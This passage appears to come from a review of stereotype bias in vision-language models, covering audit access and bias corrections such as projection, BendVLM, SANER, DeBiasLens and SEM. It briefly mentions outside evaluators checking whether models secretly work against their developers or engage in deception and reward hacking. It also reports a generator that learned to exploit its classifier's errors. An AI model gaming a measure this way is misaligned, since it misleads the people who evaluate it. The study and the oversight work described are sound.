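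The audits described earlier suggest that a visual assistant's stereotypes lie in its language model, since the bias of its image encoder poorly predicted the bias of the assistant. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces a related fault, in which a model follows what is likely in language and ignores what the picture shows. The paper studies wrong answers in general, not social stereotypes, but the same fault could lead an assistant to write "nurse" for a woman in scrubs with a doctor's badge.

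### Biases that outputs hide

A model trained to give acceptable answers can pass an output test while its activations still contain the stereotype. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion for text models in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but not Encoded Gender Bias*, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* argues that auditors should pair internal tests with tests of behavior.

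*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar pattern in visual assistants. When a photo clearly shows a worker's gender, the assistants mostly identify it correctly. When the photo is ambiguous and the assistant has to choose, some or most of them call a florist, a nurse or a preschool teacher male, even though their activations associate these jobs with women. In no case did the activations associate a job with men while the answer was female. The asymmetry existed before alignment training, which made it stronger.

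An output test would reveal only part of this. If an auditor showed an assistant ambiguous photos of florists, it would usually answer "male", which is itself a bias. The auditor would miss a second bias, the association between florists and women, which the internal test detects. The auditor might even take the answers as evidence that the assistant is free of that stereotype.

Whether the hidden association matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who only reads the answers may never encounter it. But many systems use a model's embeddings directly to search or sort photos, and *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* points out that the trained answer offers no protection there. A hidden association could also return if a developer retrains the model for a new purpose. An auditor would still need an ablation or a test on the embeddings to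 show an effect.

Hiding a concept can also make a bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested text models with the words "black" and "white", which can mean colors or races, and found that alignment made the models less likely to represent race and increased their implicit bias. Inside the models, the color black was closer to negative concepts and white to positive ones. The paper argues that a model that no longer represents race is less able to detect that an association is racist. If the same is true of images, an internal test could explain why a model that seems to ignore race gives biased answers, though a well-chosen output test would still reveal the bias.

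### How much access does an audit need?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access gives them some further information, such as the probability of each possible answer, and white-box access includes the model's weights and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

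Several of their arguments apply to stereotypes. Besides noting the limited choice of inputs, they point out that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with only black-box access also can't separate a model's behavior from the effects of its filters. Howard and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4o. They suspected that a safety filter had blocked toxic answers about obese people but couldn't confirm it.

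Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, the chatbot can't easily treat the two differently. Testing outputs could only produce many examples in which the chatbot treated them the same.

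That argument is less helpful for gender, because a vision-language model needs to represent gender in photos for legitimate searches. The auditor would instead have to show that gender doesn't affect the scores for "doctor", which is harder. Casper and colleagues say that methods for reading concepts are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

The case for access to training data has stronger support in this field. Girrbach and colleagues predicted much of the variation in CLIP's gender associations by labeling the images in LAION-400M, without examining any activations. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the original CLIP, because the company never released that model's training data.

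There are also arguments for relying on outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs show how a system behaves in practice, the same test works on any type of model, and limited access carries less risk for the developer. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI law. It said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

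The first two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. They differ on how often the additional access is worth its cost and risk. Outputs are enough to establish that a model labels female doctors as nurses, and Yasser and colleagues used them to measure the problem before and after their ablation. Internal access let them identify a head that contributes to it. The neurons Goh and colleagues found are the better argument for using internal access to discover stereotypes, although their method doesn't measure harm.

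Developers often object that giving auditors access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest safeguards such as letting auditors run internal tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. They compare this to nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts to visit facilities in person.

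### Who can inspect closed models?

Anyone with suitable hardware can examine the activations of an open model, such as CLIP or LLaVA, but the developer of a closed model decides who has access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Depending on the task, assessors can use versions of a model saved during training, source code, and training and evaluation data, and can speak with researchers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

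The program limits what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors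 can ask to speak with staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Some who argue for access now have a commercial interest in it. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing the model and using it internally. That may well be right, but Apollo has an interest in the conclusion.

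None of the announced assignments is about social stereotypes. OpenAI says the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended). Outside researchers who want to know whether an OpenAI model treats a woman in scrubs as a nurse still have to test its outputs by showing it a photo and reading its answer.

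## How well do corrections work that use no internal analysis?

People who can't inspect a model can still change the prompts they give it. A developer can also edit the model's final embeddings or train it further without knowing which components carry a stereotype.

### Asking for diversity

The simplest correction is to ask for diversity in the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five image generators and five occupations: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. It compared neutral prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with versions that added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and a request to avoid stereotypes. Each generator made 10 images per prompt, and at least two people labeled every image.

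Imagen 4.0 and SDXL Turbo responded strongly to the diversity prompt. Imagen's images of software engineers showed only White men with the neutral prompt, but 90% women and 70% Asian people with the diversity prompt. Grok-2 Image overcorrected. Its images of chief executives and software engineers went from all men to all women, and White people disappeared from its images of nurses, software engineers and teachers. Raza and colleagues describe DALL·E 3's response as limited, which fits its images of nurses and teachers, but the share of women in its images of software engineers rose from 60% to 100%. FLUX.1-dev changed inconsistently, and the share of women in its images of chief executives fell from 56% to 33%.

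Averaging their results over the five occupations gives a less favorable picture of the diversity prompt:

| Generator | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt | Distance from 50%, neutral prompt | Distance from 50%, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 points | 30 points |
| Imagen 4.0 | 58% | 84% | 32 points | 38 points |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 points | 30 points |
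| SDXL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 points | 36 points |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 points | 48 points |

The distance from an even split is calculated for each occupation and then averaged, so opposite skews don't cancel out. With 10 images per occupation, choosing each person's gender by coin flip would give an average distance of about 12 points. Only SDXL Turbo moved clearly closer to an even split. The instruction mostly produced more women regardless of the job, and nurses stayed 100% female in three of the five generators.

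One likely reason is that a generator draws each picture separately, so it can't balance a batch. If the word "diversity" makes it draw someone other than its default person, it may draw that same kind of person every time. With 10 images per prompt and no significance tests, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a switch from all men to all women could not.

Making the random choice outside the model avoids this problem. In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) keep a list of occupations for which Stable Diffusion 1.5 is biased. When a prompt mentions one, their system picks a gender at random for each image and steers the image toward it at every step of generation. They report that this brought the share of women to within four percentage points of half. The system doesn't correct for occupations that aren't on the list.

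The best-known case of overshooting is Google's Gemini app. Google enabled the app to generate images of people in early February 2024 and paused the feature about three weeks later, after it produced inaccurate and offensive images, including historical ones. According to the company's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and a request for football players shouldn't always return one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

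Raghavan doesn't say whether Google added words to users' prompts or changed the model itself, so the episode isn't evidence against prompting in particular. Any correction can fail this way if it also applies to requests that specify who should appear.

### Removing a gender direction

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, change the text embedding instead of the text. They embed phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and use projection to remove the resulting directions from a query's embedding. If z is the query's embedding and the columns of the matrix A are the gender phrases' embeddings, the corrected embedding is:

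z′ = z − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

The calculation needs no photos, labels or training.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, one for gender (positive for male) and one for everything else. The query "CEO" is at (0.6, 0.8), the average photo of a man at (0.2, 0.3) and the average photo of a woman at (−0.2, 0.25). Projection sets the query's gender value to zero, and scaling the query back to length 1 gives (0, 1).

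| Query embedding | Similarity to men | Similarity to women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| After projection, (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Men still rank first on average even though the query now contains no gender, because the photos also differ in the other dimension. The men might wear more suits, for example. Projection can also widen a gap. If the gender dimension had put women ahead by 0.08 and the other dimension had put men ahead by 0.10, men would have led by only 0.02 before the correction, and removing gender would increase their lead to at least 0.10.

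Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step that adjusts the projection so that pairs like "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" end up with similar embeddings. They tested it on FairFace with 10 searches for words such as "smart" and "evil". Average gender MaxSkew fell from 0.206 to 0.102 in a smaller CLIP model, but only to 0.200 in a larger one. For race, it fell much more in the larger model (0.768 to 0.461) than in the smaller one (0.743 to 0.638).

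Projection without calibration can also reduce accuracy. When one CLIP model classified hair color in CelebA portraits, worst-group accuracy fell from 75.9% to 61.4% after projection, but rose to 82.2% with calibration. The 61.4% may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap between them for a different model on the Waterbirds test.

### Adapting the correction to the query

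Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, object that a single gender direction can't suit every query. The difference between a male and a female nurse may not point the same way as the difference between a baby boy and a baby girl. Their method corrects each query separately:

1. A small language model rewrites "a photo of a nurse" as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". The method projects out the directions that lead from the original phrase to these versions, along with a general gender direction.
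2. From a collection of photos labeled by gender, it takes the 100 photos of men and the 100 photos of women that best match the query.
3. It moves the query's embedding as little as possible until it is equally similar, on average, to both sets.

With d as the average photo of a man minus the average photo of a woman, step 3 amounts to:

z* = z′ − ((d · z′) / (d · d)) d

The method then scales z* back to length 1. It is another projection, but it takes its direction from photos instead of words. In the two-dimensional example, d is (0.4, 0.05), and the query moves from (0, 1) to about (−0.12, 0.99). Its similarity to each group is then 0.27.

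SANER, the correction by Hirota and colleagues that reduced the male skew in Stable Diffusion, needs no labeled photos. It takes captions from MS-COCO, replaces words like "woman" with "person", and trains a small network to adjust the neutral caption's embedding. One training goal is to make the embedding of "a person is eating salad" equally similar to those of the versions with "man" and "woman". Two other goals are to keep the original captions' embeddings close to their initial values and matched to their images, so the network learns to make almost no change to texts that name a gender.

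Both studies also tested projection on FairFace with the same type of CLIP model, ViT-B/16. These are the average gender MaxSkew scores:

| Searches | No correction | Projection | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words, such as "delinquent" | 0.338 | 0.520 | 0.080 (BendVLM) |
| Adjectives | 0.229 | 0.154 | 0.089 (SANER) |
| Occupations | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.145 (SANER) |
| Activities | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.077 (SANER) |

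For occupations, SANER lowered the majority gender's share from about 70% to about 58%. Projection made the skew worse in two of the four rows. It did better on a larger CLIP model, where it cut the skew for negative words from 0.300 to 0.155, but BendVLM reached 0.086. An internal method that beats only projection therefore hasn't beaten the best output-based correction.

BendVLM had an advantage in these tests because its labeled photos came from the same dataset as the photos it searched. The improvement might be smaller when the two sets of photos look different.

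Correcting gender bias also increased racial skew. For searches about hair color, racial MaxSkew rose from 0.61 to 0.84 with BendVLM and to 0.83 with projection. The paper lists these values as KL divergence, but the two column headings must have been swapped, since KL divergence can't exceed MaxSkew. When Gerych and colleagues left out step 1 and used only the photos, racial skew didn't rise, so they attribute the increase to the projection step.

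SANER reduced racial skew when Hirota and colleagues trained it for race (from 0.574 to 0.457 for occupations), but it did little to reduce age skew. The version trained for gender lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 65.4% to 65.2%.

SANER and projection differ most on prompts that name a gender. With projection in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, prompts like "a photo of a female doctor" produced a woman 58% of the time, and the equivalent prompts for men produced a man 79% of the time. With SANER, both figures were 100%, the same as without correction. BendVLM has no built-in safeguard for such prompts, and Gerych and colleagues suggest filtering out queries that name a group before applying it.

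### Can a model recover what a correction removed?

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue that methods like projection mostly hide bias. They studied word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a fixed vector. After projection, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which people also associate with women, because removing one direction barely changes the distances between such words.

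To measure how much gender information remained, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly toward one gender before correction, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on the corrected vectors of 1,000 of these words to predict which way each had originally leaned, and tested it on the other 4,000. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the uncorrected vectors. For a second method, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training, accuracy was still 96.5%.

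Later work on CLIP addresses part of this objection. Chuang and colleagues cite the objection as a reason to calibrate their projection. Gerych and colleagues point out that a query with no gender component can still be more similar to photos of one gender, as in the two-dimensional example, and their method, BendVLM, corrects this directly. Both groups judge a correction by its search results instead of by a word's position along one direction.

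Gender can be recoverable even when search results are equal. BendVLM and SANER change only the text embeddings, so each photo's embedding contains as much gender information as before. This does no harm in a search that uses the corrected query, but it matters if a company trains its own classifier on the photo embeddings. Similarly, Gonen and Goldberg mainly worry that a résumé classifier could learn to favor men from other words associated with men, even if it never sees anyone's gender.

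*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) corrects both image and text embeddings and reports no systematic fairness advantage in training an extra network to make the correction. This helps developers with little computing power, who can calculate the correction directly instead. However, calculating it directly doesn't by itself prevent a classifier from recovering gender.

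### Retraining visual assistants

A visual assistant's answers depend heavily on its language model, so correcting image embeddings may not be enough. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* compared five corrections on five of its 22 assistants. Four of them use the same training goal, which is to minimize:

loss = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

Here p(yes) is the probability that the assistant answers "yes" when asked, for example, whether the person in a photo is a nurse.

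Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in the language model's transformer layers. LoRA keeps those weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices, which a developer can switch off later. Prompt tuning trains 20 vectors that the system inserts before each question. Pruning deletes the attention heads and other units that contribute most to the bias and least to performance on a general benchmark, which makes it the closest of the five to an internal method. The last correction adds a written reminder not to judge people by their appearance.

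The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and jobs and tested on the other half. The table gives the share with a significant gender gap and the change in score on MMBench, a general test of how well models answer questions about images.

| Correction | Traits | Skills | Jobs | Change on MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – |
| Written reminder | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% |
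| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% |
| Pruning 10% of the language model | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% |

Prompt tuning removed most of the measured bias but badly damaged the assistants. LoRA reduced bias more than the written reminder did and lowered MMBench scores by a similar amount, but it lowered scores more on another benchmark, MME (14% compared with 3%). The study recommends LoRA for cautious correction and full fine-tuning for stronger correction.

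Results varied widely between assistants, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five, halved the gaps for traits and almost eliminated them for skills and jobs. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased, fine-tuning increased the bias, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did. A developer should therefore measure an assistant's bias before deciding whether to correct it.

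The training goal is also flawed because it rewards an assistant for being equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", even though the right answer is "unsure". The researchers chose it because assistants often gave "unsure" a low probability before correction. In the researchers' examples, the corrected assistants spread their probability almost evenly over all three options, so they treat men and women alike partly by answering at random.

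### Retraining image generators

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own output. For each prompt, the model generates a batch of images and a classifier estimates the gender of each person. The method calculates the smallest set of changes that would make the batch match a target, such as half women. Training pushes the images selected for change toward their new gender and penalizes other differences from the originals.

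Training used 1,000 occupations and testing used 50 others, with 60 images per occupation. The average gap between men's and women's shares fell from 0.67 to 0.23, which means the majority gender's share fell from about 84% to about 62%. Even without bias, chance alone would give a gap of about 0.10. Training only five vectors placed before the prompt worked almost as well, with a gap of 0.24.

Shen and colleagues also tested other corrections on the same occupations. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that people of any gender can do the job reduced the gap only to 0.56. Chuang and colleagues' method increased it to 0.98, so the images for nearly every occupation showed just one gender. In their own test, which used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and different prompts, Chuang and colleagues had found that the majority gender's share, by human labels, fell from about 83% to about 76%. A correction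 that works on one version of a generator may therefore fail on another.

Correcting one trait can affect others. When Shen and colleagues trained the model to balance race alone, the gender gap rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Balancing race and gender together reduced both gaps, but the share of people over about 40 fell from 20% to 15%. Adding an age target of 25% brought that share to 24.8% without undoing the other improvements. The model can meet several targets at once, but whoever trains it has to specify each one.

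The correction was also weaker for prompts unlike those used in training. The average gap between racial groups fell from 0.42 to 0.09 for the standard prompt, "a photo of the face of" someone with a given job, but only from 0.39 to 0.30 for 40 prompts taken from real image captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting".

Training the generator's text encoder reduced the gender gap about as much as training its image-making network, but training the image-making network could spoil the texture of people's skin. It also produced some images that the classifier labeled as one gender and people would see as the other. The model had partly learned to exploit the classifier's errors, and a test that used only automatic labels would have counted this as success. Shen and colleagues recommend training the text encoder or the added prompt vectors instead.

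### Balancing the training data

The most expensive option is to change the data and retrain the model. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They distinguish representation bias (a general preference for one group) from association bias (a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation). Only association bias is a stereotype as defined here.

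Their algorithm gives each training pair a weight q so that two averages over the dataset are close to zero:

average of q(s − π) ≈ 0

average of q(s − π)y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. If 10 pairs involve doctors, 2 of them women and 8 men, and π is 0.5, the doctors contribute 2 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.5 = −3 to the second sum. Dropping six of the pairs with men brings this contribution to zero. The researchers used the weights to decide which pairs to drop and kept about 90% of the data.

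One study measured representation bias by testing whether models matched random ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people, more closely with "man" or "woman". The preference depended almost entirely on the data used last in training. Switching to balanced data for the final 10% of training removed most of the preference, and switching back to the original data restored it.

Association bias changed only gradually, in proportion to how long a model trained on balanced data, whether early or late in training. Fine-tuning an existing model on balanced data will therefore weaken the link between "nurse" and women much less than it weakens a general preference for "man". Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start of training.

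Data balancing can also be extended to break links between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases. A model might associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, even if the dataset has equal numbers of male and female pilots. In tests, these extra conditions reduced representation bias but made association bias worse than it was with simple balancing, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once.

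Balancing didn't make the models significantly worse at recognizing men and women, so it avoids the problem that projection has with "female doctor". But it removed many pictures of people. The models got better at classifying objects and animals, and worse at matching photos with captions because many photos in the matching tests show people.

With better data and a newer architecture, balancing no longer reduced performance. The researchers trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples, after discarding pairs whose text didn't match the image, and balanced the data for only one. The model trained on balanced data was slightly better at both tasks. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 77.5%, compared with 77.0% for the other model, and it found the right caption among its top five for 87.1% of COCO photos, compared with 86.0%.

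The balanced model's stereotypes were weaker than the unbalanced model's but still strong. The researchers showed each model one photo of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the most biased occupation on FairFace, the unbalanced model chose the same gender about 69% of the time and the balanced model about 65%. On two other photo collections, balancing reduced the corresponding gap by 12% and 28%.

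## Do corrections aimed at internal features work better in encoders and assistants?

A correction aimed at internal features should outperform BendVLM and SANER, which cut CLIP's gender skew by more than half in their papers' own tests without looking inside the model. It should also outperform the same procedure applied to randomly chosen features.

### DeBiasLens: switching off gender features

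An and colleagues call their correction DeBiasLens. It has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the output of the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder or both. For images, they used about 87,000 face photos from FairFace, and for text, about 12,000 captions of photos of men and women. This step needs no labels.
2. Use labels to pick features. A feature belongs to a group if it is active for at least 90% of that group's samples and for less than 90% of every other group's. Among these features, keep the one with the highest average activation in the group. For gender, this gives one male and one female feature.
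3. Set the chosen features to zero, rebuild the embedding, and mix the result with the original.

The mixing formula is:

v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

Here v is the original embedding, v̂ is the rebuilt one, and α is the strength of the correction. An and colleagues mostly use α = 0.6, so 40% of the original embedding remains.

The rule for picking features is loose. A feature that is active for 91% of women and 89% of men would count as female.

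The table shows average gender MaxSkew for the top 1,000 results on FairFace, using the CLIP model ViT-B/16. The stereotype prompts are 25 phrases from the BendVLM study.

| Correction | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | – |
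| DeBiasLens, image encoder | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| DeBiasLens, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| DeBiasLens, both encoders | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.103 |

For occupations, applying DeBiasLens to the text encoder lowered the majority gender's share from about 70% to about 59%, compared with 58% for SANER and 55% for BendVLM. DeBiasLens had the lowest skew for adjectives and stereotype prompts, but it beat BendVLM on the stereotype prompts by only about half a percentage point. For activities, it did clearly worse than both other methods.

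Correcting both encoders worked less well than correcting the text encoder alone. In a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the image encoder was the better target. Correcting it lowered the skew for occupations from 0.315 to 0.204, while correcting the text encoder lowered it only to 0.276 and increased the skew for activities. An and colleagues suggest that the larger model's higher image resolution explains the reversal, but two models are too few to test that, so a developer would have to try correcting each encoder.

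The correction also worked on images from outside FairFace, reducing average skew from 0.182 to 0.121 on PATA and the parallel images that Fraser and Kiritchenko made.

### Did the gender features matter?

An and colleagues compared switching off the chosen features in the image encoder with switching off random ones. The autoencoder keeps only 20 features active for each photo, so a few features picked at random are usually inactive already, and switching them off changes almost nothing. The scores for random features therefore mostly show the effect of rebuilding the embedding.

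| Skew measured | No correction | Random features off, strength 0.6 | Matching features off, strength 0.6 | Random features off, full strength | Matching features off, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.219 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| Age | 1.012 | 0.958 | 0.832 | 0.901 | 0.727 |
| Race | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.558 | 0.576 | 0.435 |

"Matching" means using gender features for gender skew, age features for age skew and race features for race skew. The uncorrected values for age and race follow from the reductions that An and colleagues report.

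At a strength of 0.6, random features accounted for 0.078 of the 0.080 drop in gender skew. At full strength, switching off the age features reduced gender skew more (to 0.092) than switching off the gender features did. An and colleagues point out that 10 of the 25 age features respond mainly to one gender.

The age and race features had an effect beyond that of random features, which produced only 30% of the drop in age skew and 19% of the drop in race skew at a strength of 0.6. The age result is harder to read as a correction of stereotypes because 31% of the people in the test photos are in their twenties. If the target is an equal share for each of FairFace's nine age groups, a search that ignored age would have an age skew of about 1.03, close to CLIP's 1.01.

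A correction that improves one trait can also worsen another. Switching off the age features at full strength left race skew at 0.630, slightly above its uncorrected level and well above the 0.576 that resulted from switching off random features.

This control covers the image encoder, but the best search scores came from the text encoder. In the text encoder, An and colleagues report that switching off gender features lowered gender skew but hardly affected age skew. That suggests the text features are more specific, though it doesn't show how much of the drop in gender skew came from rebuilding the embedding.

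### Why would rebuilding an embedding reduce skew?

An and colleagues argue that rebuilding stops gender from lying along one direction shared by all photos, because each photo activates a different set of features. A search compares every photo with a single text vector, so it is sensitive to shared directions.

As with projection, most of the gender information remains. A classifier identified gender correctly from 95.9% of the original embeddings, 95.2% of the mixed ones and 92.7% of the fully rebuilt ones.

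A less favorable explanation is that rebuilding discards all kinds of detail. If a ranking depends less on the query, its gender balance will move toward that of the photo collection, which is half women. Accuracy losses on ImageNette, a test with ten easy categories of objects, are consistent with this explanation. The corrected image encoder's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.5% at a strength of 0.6 and to 59.1% at full strength. However, the autoencoder was trained only on faces, so it probably rebuilds faces better than it rebuilds objects.

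The text encoder's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.5% at a strength of 0.6 and to 87.8% at full strength. Its skew for adjectives was lowest at 0.6 and nearly doubled at full strength, from 0.071 to 0.132. An and colleagues chose 0.6 after comparing such results, so the text encoder's scores may be slightly too favorable.

The same table contains an unexplained discrepancy. A strength of zero leaves the embedding unchanged, so both encoders should have CLIP's original skew of 0.219, but the table gives 0.188 for the image encoder and 0.167 for the text encoder. Small differences between strengths are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

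### SEM: reweighting the concepts in a query

*SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) changes only the text embedding of a query. Its autoencoder has 16,384 features and was trained on 8.5 million general captions rather than faces. Training took about 1.5 hours on one GPU, according to the paper's supplement.

DeBiasLens switches off a few features for every input, while SEM adjusts all the features for each query. It gives each feature two scores between 0 and 1:

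- The content score is the share of 328 neutral phrases, such as "A rocky canyon carved by a river", for which the feature is less active than it is for the query.
- The bias score is high if the feature is more active for phrases about one group, such as "A portrait of a man", than for both the neutral phrases and phrases about other groups.

The two scores give a multiplier M, which moves the feature's value toward or away from its typical value for neutral phrases:

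M = (1 + content score − bias score)²

new value = M × old value + (1 − M) × neutral value

For the query "a photo of a doctor", if the neutral values are zero, a "doctor" feature with a content score of 1.0 and a bias score of 0.1 has a multiplier of 3.61, so its value more than triples. A "male" feature with a content score of 0.5 and a bias score of 1.0 has a multiplier of 0.25, so it loses three quarters of its value.

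The formula corrects the strongest stereotypes least. If "doctor" activates the "male" feature more than any neutral phrase does, that feature's content score is also 1.0, so the multiplier is 1 and the feature keeps its full value. Its share of the embedding still shrinks, because the "doctor" feature grows.

Guimard and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder separates gender from occupation. They trained one classifier to recognize occupations in phrases like "a photo of a female doctor", and a second to predict gender from the first one's scores. The second was right 92.3% of the time with CLIP's embeddings and 80.0% with the autoencoder's features (chance is 50%). The features seem to mix gender and occupation less, but there are also many more of them than embedding dimensions. A random expansion of the embeddings to the same size would have been a useful control for this.

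### What do labeled photos add?

SEM needs no labeled photos, while BendVLM uses them to make each query equally similar to the photos of each group. Guimard and colleagues tested each method alone and then both together, which helps to separate the effect of extracted concepts from that of labels. These are average KL divergences on FairFace for stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal", with SEM in its fullest version:

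| Correction | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | 0.114 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| Projection | 0.335 | 0.034 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.415 | 0.052 | 0.267 | 0.169 |
| SEM | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| BendVLM | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| SEM and BendVLM | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

For gender, BendVLM's labeled photos reduce bias far more than SEM's extracted concepts. With ViT-B/16, SEM alone removed 37% of the divergence and BendVLM alone removed 94%. Adding SEM to BendVLM improved the score by only 0.002 in one model and worsened it by the same amount in the other. Measured by MaxSkew, the majority gender's share fell from about 71% to 65% with SEM, 56% with BendVLM and 55% with both.

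For race, the two methods complement each other. Adding SEM to BendVLM lowered the divergence by more than 40% in both models.

The comparison is an imperfect test of labels, because BendVLM also uses projection and its labeled photos again came from the collection it searched. But the gap for gender is so large that these two factors are unlikely to explain it.

Among the methods that don't use labeled photos, SEM was not always the best. In ViT-L/14, plain projection reduced gender divergence to 0.034, while SEM barely changed it. In ViT-B/16, projection more than doubled the divergence, but SEM reduced it. On UTKFace, SEM increased ViT-L/14's gender divergence from 0.040 to 0.055. SEM is safer than projection if a developer can't measure the result, but it is worth trying both if they can.

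Neither paper compares SEM with DeBiasLens, and their tests use different numbers of results. But BendVLM scored about the same in both (a gender MaxSkew of 0.091 and 0.105 for stereotype prompts with ViT-B/16), so the scores can be roughly compared. DeBiasLens's 0.081 is much better than SEM's 0.256. However, DeBiasLens used gender labels to choose its features and an autoencoder trained on captions about people, so this comparison also favors the method with more information about gender.

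### What does the autoencoder add?

One version of SEM uses no phrases about gender or race. A language model writes 10 paraphrases of the query, and the method takes each feature's median activation across them. It then weakens every feature with a low content score. Guimard and colleagues tested this version with some of these steps removed. The table shows gender KL divergence on FairFace, where lower is better, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where higher is better.

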